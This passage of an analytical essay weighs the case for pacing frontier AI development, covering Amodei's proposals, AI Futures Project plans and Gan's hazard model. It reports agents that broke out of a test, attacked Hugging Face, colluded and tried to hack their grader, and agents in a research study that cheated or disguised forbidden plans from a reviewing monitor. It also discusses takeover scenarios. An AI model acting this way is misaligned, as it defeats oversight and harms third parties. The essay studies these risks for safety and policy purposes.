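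Several people disputed that claim in the comments on his post. One thought it was a strong claim and that Barnett couldn't establish it by calling the alternative speciesist. Another argued that people today share genes and culture with their descendants, who will therefore care about many of the same things, while an AI has no such connection. Barnett answered that developers train AI on human data, so its values won't be random, and that people alive today don't share a single set of values anyway. In a reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a commenter added that the kinds of beings that exist might matter much more than their number, and that humans who reflect carefully are more likely to reach conclusions the commenter would endorse.

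A better answer, because it doesn't assume that human values are best, is that the AI systems in question would be unusual, having seized control by force, probably after rushed development. They seem less likely to care about others' welfare than successors that people had designed carefully. Barnett has no evidence that they would be equally good, and these circumstances are at least some reason to expect them to be worse.

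Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also on their book's website. They say they care about non-human minds and hope that humanity will one day share the universe with them. But they think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. It could use the available resources for its own goals and prevent any other civilisation from developing. Soares illustrates this with a story in which an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Like their estimate of extinction, these are predictions about systems nobody has built, but they address the assumption that Barnett says his opponents leave unsupported.

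Other commenters pointed out that not knowing AI systems' goals is a reason to wait, since researchers could use the time to study them. Suppose a future run by AI is equally likely to be worth twice as much as a human-run one or nothing at all. Handing over control now would then be worth the same on average as keeping it. Finding out first would be worth 50% more on average, because people could hand over control if the AI future would be better and keep it if not.

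Barnett replied that a delay could entrench human values that are worse than those AI would have developed. This is a fair objection to the example, which assumes that people would give up control after learning that AI would use it better, when they might well refuse. But their refusal is a reason to hurry only if the expected loss from it exceeds the expected loss from handing the future to the wrong AI, and Barnett himself holds that nobody knows enough to say that it does.

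### Nobody agreed to the gamble

All of these calculations add up gains and losses for people who never chose to take the risk. Yudkowsky objects that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countries in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Nobody has asked the families either. He also thinks the odds are terrible, but one can make this objection even if they are good, since a patient's consent matters even when an operation is likely to help.

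An advocate of acceleration argued in another forum discussion that stopping the development of a cancer cure harms the patients who then die, even if the loss is described as a forgone benefit. Those patients never agreed to a delay. Another participant answered that this is true only if developing the cure doesn't seriously endanger other people. The advocate admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

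Requiring everyone's consent would not settle the question either, because one person could keep a cure from everybody else forever by refusing a launch, or force the launch by refusing a delay. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a handful of developers deciding for the whole world, and weaker against a decision the public can influence. It also counts more heavily against launching than against waiting, because people who dislike a delay can campaign to end it, while nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. However, a delay is just as permanent for the people who die during it.

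## The case for slowing down only near dangerous capability levels

One alternative to a race or a ban is to build advanced AI but save most of the delay for the final stage, when researchers have powerful systems to study. Bostrom advises one version, which is to reach that stage early and then pause. Amodei's version is the most influential. His company, Anthropic, would have to slow down under his plan, but it might also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

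Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment (how far they behave as people intend) would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models.

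### What changed Amodei's mind

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The other is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, the agents set up an unauthorised message board and helped one another even when this meant failing their tasks. They also tried to hack the program that graded them.

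The incident hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that current agents can misbehave together, but the botnet scenario is Amodei's extrapolation, and he gives no probability for it.

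Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the simple model, a smaller reduction would be enough to justify the wait. If the risk is 20 percent today, a two-year delay is worthwhile for the person with 40 years left if it lowers the risk below about 16 percent, and for the person counting deaths if it lowers the risk below about 19 percent. It is less clear whether anyone can obtain those two years.

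His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including badges and laptops, and let them publish what they find. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This may need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, starting with shared interests such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

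Several of his competitors supported him. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the plan, but said that a handful of companies must not control AI. Governments were less keen. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

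### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, which made a law more likely than before. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the details:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new leading model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
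- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training or use of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators inside the companies would check safety practices.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend this.
- Regulators could stop a model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

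The fourth principle is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. If each model can start work on its successor the day it is finished, people have no time to find out whether something is wrong with it. A waiting period sets a minimum time between one model and the next. For the fifth principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but he prefers capability thresholds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

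Amodei also described what Anthropic had done without a law requiring it. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model. It used the time to improve alignment and make the model's weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and more than a hundred others were following. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new leading model for research into more capable ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

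OpenAI published a proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and would raise those limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. UA.News notes that the proposal does not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

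### Risk as a result of choices

In Part 2, Amodei also argues that the probability of catastrophe depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, and how societies govern the models. He believes people can make it very small with the right choices. People have long asked him whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, as though building it meant rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks this is a mistake.

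If P(doom) were fixed, waiting would achieve nothing, and the only question would be whether to build at once or never. If it depends on how people build, each way of building has its own expected value. With the invented numbers used at the start, a rushed project with an 18 percent risk is worse than not building, while a careful one with a 5 percent risk is better. Someone can oppose the rushed project and support the careful one without changing their values. An estimate of P(doom) is then incomplete unless it specifies who builds the system and how.

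This is a good objection to treating P(doom) as fixed, but it doesn't show that there is a safe enough way to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that the risk depends on people's choices and still think that every way of building it today would probably kill everyone.

No single company makes all the choices. Suppose five companies each carry an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6 percent. That total falls only to 7.8 percent if one company eliminates its risk, but to 4.9 percent if all five halve theirs.

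Amodei therefore relies heavily on influencing other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A law would not depend on this influence.

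### Ten years by treaty

In July 2026, before Amodei talked about pacing, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or say what form a slowdown should take.

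The AI Futures Project makes more definite proposals in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that describes what the group thinks should happen, whereas its *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make all AI research public, which makes cheating easier to detect and gives companies less reason to pursue breakthroughs they can't keep to themselves.

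Whether ten years is too long depends heavily on how high the risk would be without the delay. The table uses the simple model to show how far the risk would have to fall by 2040 for the wait to be worthwhile. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for a takeoff at full speed.

| What the delay costs | If the risk in 2030 is 20% | If the risk in 2030 is 75% |
|---|---|---|
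| One's own death, with 40 years left | No reduction is enough | Below 68% |
| Deaths among everyone alive | Below 14% | Below 73% |
| Extinction from causes other than AI | Below 19% | Below 75% |

If the risk from AI is 75 percent, almost any progress on safety justifies a ten-year delay, even for someone who counts only their own life. If the risk is 20 percent, that person should reject Plan A even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

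### Four ways to slow down at home

A treaty may take years to negotiate, so the AI Futures Project has also proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. *How to pace the US frontier* presents four tentative options.

The simplest option is a temporary halt to capability improvements. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, so the group treats a halt as a stopgap.

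A second option would reserve at least 70 percent of each company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Since inspectors would struggle to distinguish safety research from other research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would therefore be funding work that its competitors could also use. The group assumes that the safety work would still advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of computing power on capability research.

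Instead of dividing up computing power, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. This wait would be at least three times as long as Amodei's. It would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals. The public would also get each model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

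The nine-month rule restricts companies more as AI becomes more useful. If the gain from AI assistance doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo guesses, a nine-month-old model gives less than a third of the newest model's gain. When the newest model makes programmers twice as fast, the older one makes them about 1.3 times as fast, and when the newest makes them 20 times as fast, the older one makes them about 6.5 times as fast. These figures ignore that the rule itself would slow the doubling.

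In principle, the group most favors a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient method. It would also put most of the delay late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and capable AI can help with safety research. But the estimates would be subjective. Companies would press assessors to lower them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

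The 1 percent comes from an example built on guesses. At full speed, the group supposes, going from AI that can do all coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With a ceiling in place, the United States could reduce this to about 40 percent and stay ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each one carries the same independent risk r, then a 60 percent chance of avoiding a takeover requires

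(1 − r)^54 = 0.6,

so r is about 0.94 percent. That matches the group's rough figure. Without the ceiling, the same calculation gives about 2.5 percent a month.

But 18 months is the length of a takeoff at full speed, and pacing is meant to make it longer. The group thinks domestic rules could add at most a year or so before China caught up. An extra year would bring the total to 90 company-months, and a 1 percent risk in each would add up to about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit of less than 0.6 percent per company-month. The group expects the risk to vary over the takeoff, so a real limit would not be a constant 1 percent. The total risk matters more than the monthly figure, and keeping that total the same over a longer takeoff would require a lower average.

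The group admits that even a 1 percent risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Reducing the risk from 75 to 40 percent would still be worth a year's wait to everyone in the simple model. The person with 40 years left would have a 59 percent chance of a good outcome instead of 25 percent.

All the forecasters want aggressive pacing to begin by roughly the time the automated coder arrives, and their median forecasts for that are between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to begin it now. Starting early builds experience and sets a precedent, but it adds more time before the automated coder than after it. They all support trying a moderate version immediately.

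### Slowing down only if a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants faster innovation, makes a more conditional proposal. It finds good evidence for the letter's first claim, that AI companies are rapidly automating their own research, but weaker evidence for the other two, that this automation is seriously dangerous and that pacing is the right response. Full automation might speed up progress dramatically, or it might only continue the present trend.

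IFP therefore wants the government to specify in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. If no company crossed a threshold, none would have to slow down. Even with this pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

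In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures that would be useful even if the danger proves small. They include legal protection for whistleblowers, at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its owner uses it for.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the conditional approach is better. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that automated research becomes dangerous, and that in this case a year's slowdown would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Otherwise the slowdown has no benefit. In either case, it causes a loss of 0.76 points, based on the death rate used earlier. Slowing down regardless has an expected gain of 0.5 points and a loss of 0.76, so it isn't worth it. Slowing down only in the dangerous case has the same expected gain, but the expected loss is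 less than 0.1 points.

Slowing down regardless can become the better policy if danger is likely and the warning system is poor. If the chance of danger is 50 percent and the government misses a quarter of the dangerous cases, slowing down regardless has a net gain of about 1.7 points, against 1.6 for the conditional rule. The AI Futures Project gives reasons to expect such misses. A government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may not agree that companies have reached a milestone until the companies have passed more dangerous ones.

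### Too little, or too convenient

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports most of Amodei's legal proposals but thinks they fall far short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make AI safe. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz says he doesn't explain how it would find out. Mowshowitz also worries that companies could comply with the rules only on paper. Anthropic already writes one safety document to comply with Californian law and follows another. Evaluators haven't received the same access as employees because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

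Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason doesn't apply to a pause that includes everyone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, and have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator exists.

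Some people think even Plan A is too weak. One commenter, who puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98 percent if the laboratories continue roughly as they are, objected that controls on large data centres won't stop someone from publishing an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. This commenter would ban researchers from sharing such discoveries. The team behind Plan A replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could secretly run it. The team accepts that a stricter version, Plan S, which aims for a much longer delay, might be better than its own recommendation.

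Other critics distrust the motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because the threat of government penalties backs the supervisors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading laboratories of trying to form a cartel. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, asked why companies that fear superintelligence don't simply agree not to build it.

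The delay to Anthropic's next model is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when training starts. In October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models in September and November. The blogger believes the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when to resume.

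Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that the announcement was good for business, because index funds had to buy the shares that day whatever Amodei wrote.

Amodei answers some of these complaints in Part 2. He says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wants authorities to be able to block models, which would partly supply the penalties Karpf found missing. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, neither of which a company seeking protection from regulation would normally want. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, because capture usually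 happens slowly and out of public view. A company that stops alone falls behind, and competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to stop together, which partly answers Sacks's question. But Altman said laboratories need not wait for legislation or an exemption to begin, so the legal obstacle is a poor excuse for doing nothing.

A commercial motive is a reason to check Amodei's claims and to let somebody else set the thresholds, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, comes closer to treating it as such evidence by suggesting that laboratories stress security problems because they plan to sell security products. Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, so his motives deserve the same suspicion.

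The better argument that people overstate the danger is that the evidence of acceleration is mixed. IFP notes that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic, but its estimate is much smaller when it includes other laboratories. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could be wrong about how soon automated research becomes dangerous.

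The harm from that error depends on the rule. If AI turns out to add little to research, banning the use of the newest models for research would barely slow anyone down, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks sceptics might accept such a ban. But a rule that leaves only 5 percent of computing power for improving models would slow progress whether or not the danger was real.

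## Whether less time means more danger

Most of the calculations above assume that safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by some proportion each year. Under that assumption, a faster timeline or takeoff means more danger when advanced AI arrives. But extra time doesn't make AI safer by itself. If a developer takes twice as long to make the same advances and learns nothing about controlling its models, it just runs models it can't fully control for twice as long.

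In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Texas A&M economist Gan models how much safety research has to achieve for extra time to help. The model covers the takeoff period.

### How speed changes the danger

The model describes the danger at any moment by a hazard rate. This is roughly the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in a given month, if they haven't lost it already:

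hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of running the current model for a month, k is the step hazard of each unit of new capability, and v is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard. H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The pace, v, affects the monthly step hazard but not the monthly state hazard. If a developer halves its pace, the takeoff lasts twice as many months. The total step hazard stays the same because the hazard in each month halves, but the total state hazard doubles.

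Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes ten months over a series of advances. The state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazards add up to 0.1. The total is 0.2, which gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. At half speed, the total rises to 0.3 and the chance to 26 percent. Safety research must cut the hazards by a third, on average, to bring the chance back to 18 percent. If it halves them, the chance falls to 14 percent and the slower schedule is safer.

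### A takeoff with a year to spare

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example of a risk ceiling, described earlier: an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which regulation could lower to about 40 percent, and about 12 months of delay before China catches up. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers only "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

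Other assumptions are Gan's own. Computing power doubles every six months. A company working at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. By the end of the takeoff, AI makes capability research ten times as fast as it was at the start, using the same computing power.

The company therefore takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half, and so in the last three months. At the end, the hazard rate is 1.2 a month. If that rate lasted for a month, the probability of a catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

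The model also requires an estimate of how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. For the pause to do that, each month of safety research at its usual share of computing power must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan calls this a productivity of 1. At 0.5, the same research produces half as much knowledge.

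So anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's guess has to believe in a productivity of 1, and no experiment supports that value. The project also wanted most of the delay to come late in the takeoff, so Gan's pause at the start only loosely represents its proposal.

If research is that productive, the effect of a year's delay depends heavily on how the company uses its computing power. The table shows Gan's results.

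| How the company uses a 12-month delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75% |
| Pause from month ten, with all computing power serving customers | 63% |
| Pause at the start, with safety research at its usual 5% | 40% |
| Pause at the start, with capability research's share moved to safety | 15% |
| Pause at the start, with all computing power on safety, then the usual 5% | 9% |
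| The same pause, with all spare computing power still on safety afterwards | 2% |

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. Gan simulates reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposed. These minimums stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30, and if the safety research is useless, they raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes companies do AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the time it adds comes near the end of the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

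An early pause still helps a little in this case. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then spends less time at each dangerous level. But a 12-month pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

This result assumes that a rushed step is no more dangerous than a slow one. Many people fear instead that a pause would leave computing power unused and lead to a sudden, badly supervised jump. On Gan's numbers, the benefit of the early pause would disappear if catching up raised the total step hazard by about a quarter.

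### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to promise that the danger will never exceed a set monthly level and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to keep both promises. In the scenario, the ceiling on danger is a hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. A full-speed takeoff would exceed this ceiling from month 13 onwards.

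Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to get below the ceiling. Even if a company uses all its computing power for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at a productivity of 1, because Gan assumes that 20 times the usual computing power produces only 2.7 times the usual learning. Getting below the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

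The government has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of allowed delay. Less productive research takes proportionally longer, so the lowest productivity that could possibly work is

17.2/30 = 0.57.

With less time than that, no set of rules can fulfill both promises. Pausing earlier or later doesn't help, because there isn't enough time to learn what the final model requires.

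A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough either, since a company that puts all its computing power into safety has none left for building anything. Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work, in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the company can then repeat its original full-speed schedule with an eighth of it instead of half. The other seven eighths still go to safety research, and every advance arrives exactly a year late.

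This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is that small only because computing power grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes after the takeoff. If the government could rule out any productivity below 1, a version with seven and a half months of learning would leave the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose about 4 percent. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor show that none exists.

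The monthly ceiling offers less protection than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If research is weak, enforcing the ceiling can even increase the risk. Gan simulates this case with a research productivity of 0.25 and sets the dangers so that a full-speed takeoff still carries a 75 percent risk. In that simulation, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling falls 52 months behind schedule, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 95 percent because the monthly danger, though lower, lasts much longer.

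### How productive is productive enough

A pause can be worthwhile even if productivity is below 0.57, which is the requirement for keeping a strict ceiling within a strict deadline. The next table applies Gan's formulas to the three people from the simple model. It shows how productive safety research must be for a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff to improve each person's chance of a good outcome. This assumes that safety keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power and that development follows its original schedule after the pause.

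| What the delay costs | If the full-speed risk is 75% | If it is 10% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own death, with 40 years left | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Deaths among everyone alive | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Extinction from causes other than AI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Someone who accepts the 75 percent figure should want the pause even if safety research is 25 times less productive than Gan assumes. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and counts only their own life should want it only if the research is at least two thirds as productive as Gan assumes. Uncertainty about productivity therefore matters most to people who think the risk is small and the harm from delay is large.

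Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The two thresholds for keeping both promises stayed at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan lowered the ceiling along with the risk. At a 5 percent risk, the new ceiling is 0.0018 a month, about 27 times stricter than the original. Scaling down Gan's figures suggests that a full-speed takeoff with a 5 percent risk would never break the original ceiling.

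A longer takeoff makes the promises easier to keep but increases what customers lose. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, because researchers have more time. But customers following the safest plan would get nothing for four of the five years and lose 43 percent of the value.

The thresholds depend much more on whether early safety work still protects people once models become more capable. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete during the takeoff, the plan of learning first needs a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the AI Futures Project's guess implies.

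### Whether safety progress follows the calendar or capability

In Gan's main scenario, AI greatly speeds up capability research but doesn't speed up safety research at all. This assumption favours an early pause. A month of pause helps most at the start. If safety research keeps its usual share, a month of pause after about month 16 adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous by then and little of the takeoff remains in which new knowledge could reduce the danger.

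The AI Futures Project and Bostrom both prefer to delay later, when researchers have more capable AI to study or to help them. Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to pause is still at the start. If half of what researchers learn early on also becomes obsolete, the best time moves to month nine, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

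A threefold speedup may be too low, since the same scenario makes capability research ten times as fast. The danger might also continue after the takeoff, and Gan finds that late delay is worth more in that case. The model can't settle who is right, but it implies that late delay is better if stronger AI makes safety research much faster and older safety methods don't work on newer AI systems.

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from an experiment in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, seeking power, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

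Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. A second AI system checked the agents' code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the test questions. The researchers also threw out any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

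The agents found a separate working method for each of the ten problems. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For every problem, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, which is some evidence that safety knowledge doesn't immediately become obsolete.

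Twenty-eight human safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents were far cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a person.

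Another part of the study more closely resembles a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If each model can do most of the alignment work on a stronger successor, safety research could keep up with a faster takeoff.

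But people already knew how to measure these problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, asked whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it helps the people building new models. The August study answers this only for tasks with a clear score. If a kind of failure first appears in a much more capable model, an agent has no test for it to improve on. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

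They raise another concern that supports the calendar view. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. At half an hour of training per attempt, five agents can make 150 attempts in two days. If each attempt took a week, the same 150 attempts would take 30 weeks, more than a third of an 18-month takeoff. Running more agents in parallel would help, but an agent that needs the result of one experiment to choose the next would still have to wait. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

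Better safety methods don't necessarily lower the risk, either. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder notes that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes backfire. For example, if a reckless developer will launch once the risk falls to 30 percent, a technique that cuts the risk from 40 percent to 30 leads them to launch sooner.

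### Agents that break the rules

Chen and colleagues caught the agents in the August study cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating.

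Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

If more capable models become harder to monitor, AI could do more of the safety research just as people lose the ability to check it. Gan tests versions in which safety research becomes more productive or its results become obsolete, but none in which its productivity falls as AI improves. If productivity did fall, early research would be worth even more, and a faster takeoff would be more dangerous than the main scenario suggests.

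The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, described earlier, shows that agents can also go far beyond their instructions outside a controlled experiment. It is mainly evidence of state hazard, because OpenAI had already built the agents and was running them in a test. A halt to training new models would not have prevented the attack. Similarly, the AI Futures Project thinks that a company that catches its models doing something clearly misaligned should above all stop using them until it has a good remedy, though slowing down would probably help too.

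Teams of agents may be a particular problem. In a separate study, Anthropic's researchers found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This fits what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents helped one another even at the expense of their own tasks. A company that speeds up its research by running large teams of agents could therefore raise the state hazard without building a more capable model.

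The July attack doesn't show whether alignment is getting better or worse. Companies now run far more agents, for longer and with more freedom, so serious incidents could become more common even if each agent behaved better. To measure a trend, researchers would need to compare rates of misbehaviour on similar tasks across several generations of models. The attack does show that a leading company's safeguards were not good enough for the agents it already had, which is a reason to doubt that safety is keeping pace with capabilities. It also gave researchers a real failure to study, which could not have happened without capable agents.

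### Why an earlier start could be safer

Some people think advanced AI would be safer if it came soon, provided the takeoff is slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, argues that today's leading laboratories are few, mostly recognise the risk, and may be more cautious than later ones. Building AI also takes so much computing power that it is obvious who is doing it, which might not be true in a few decades.

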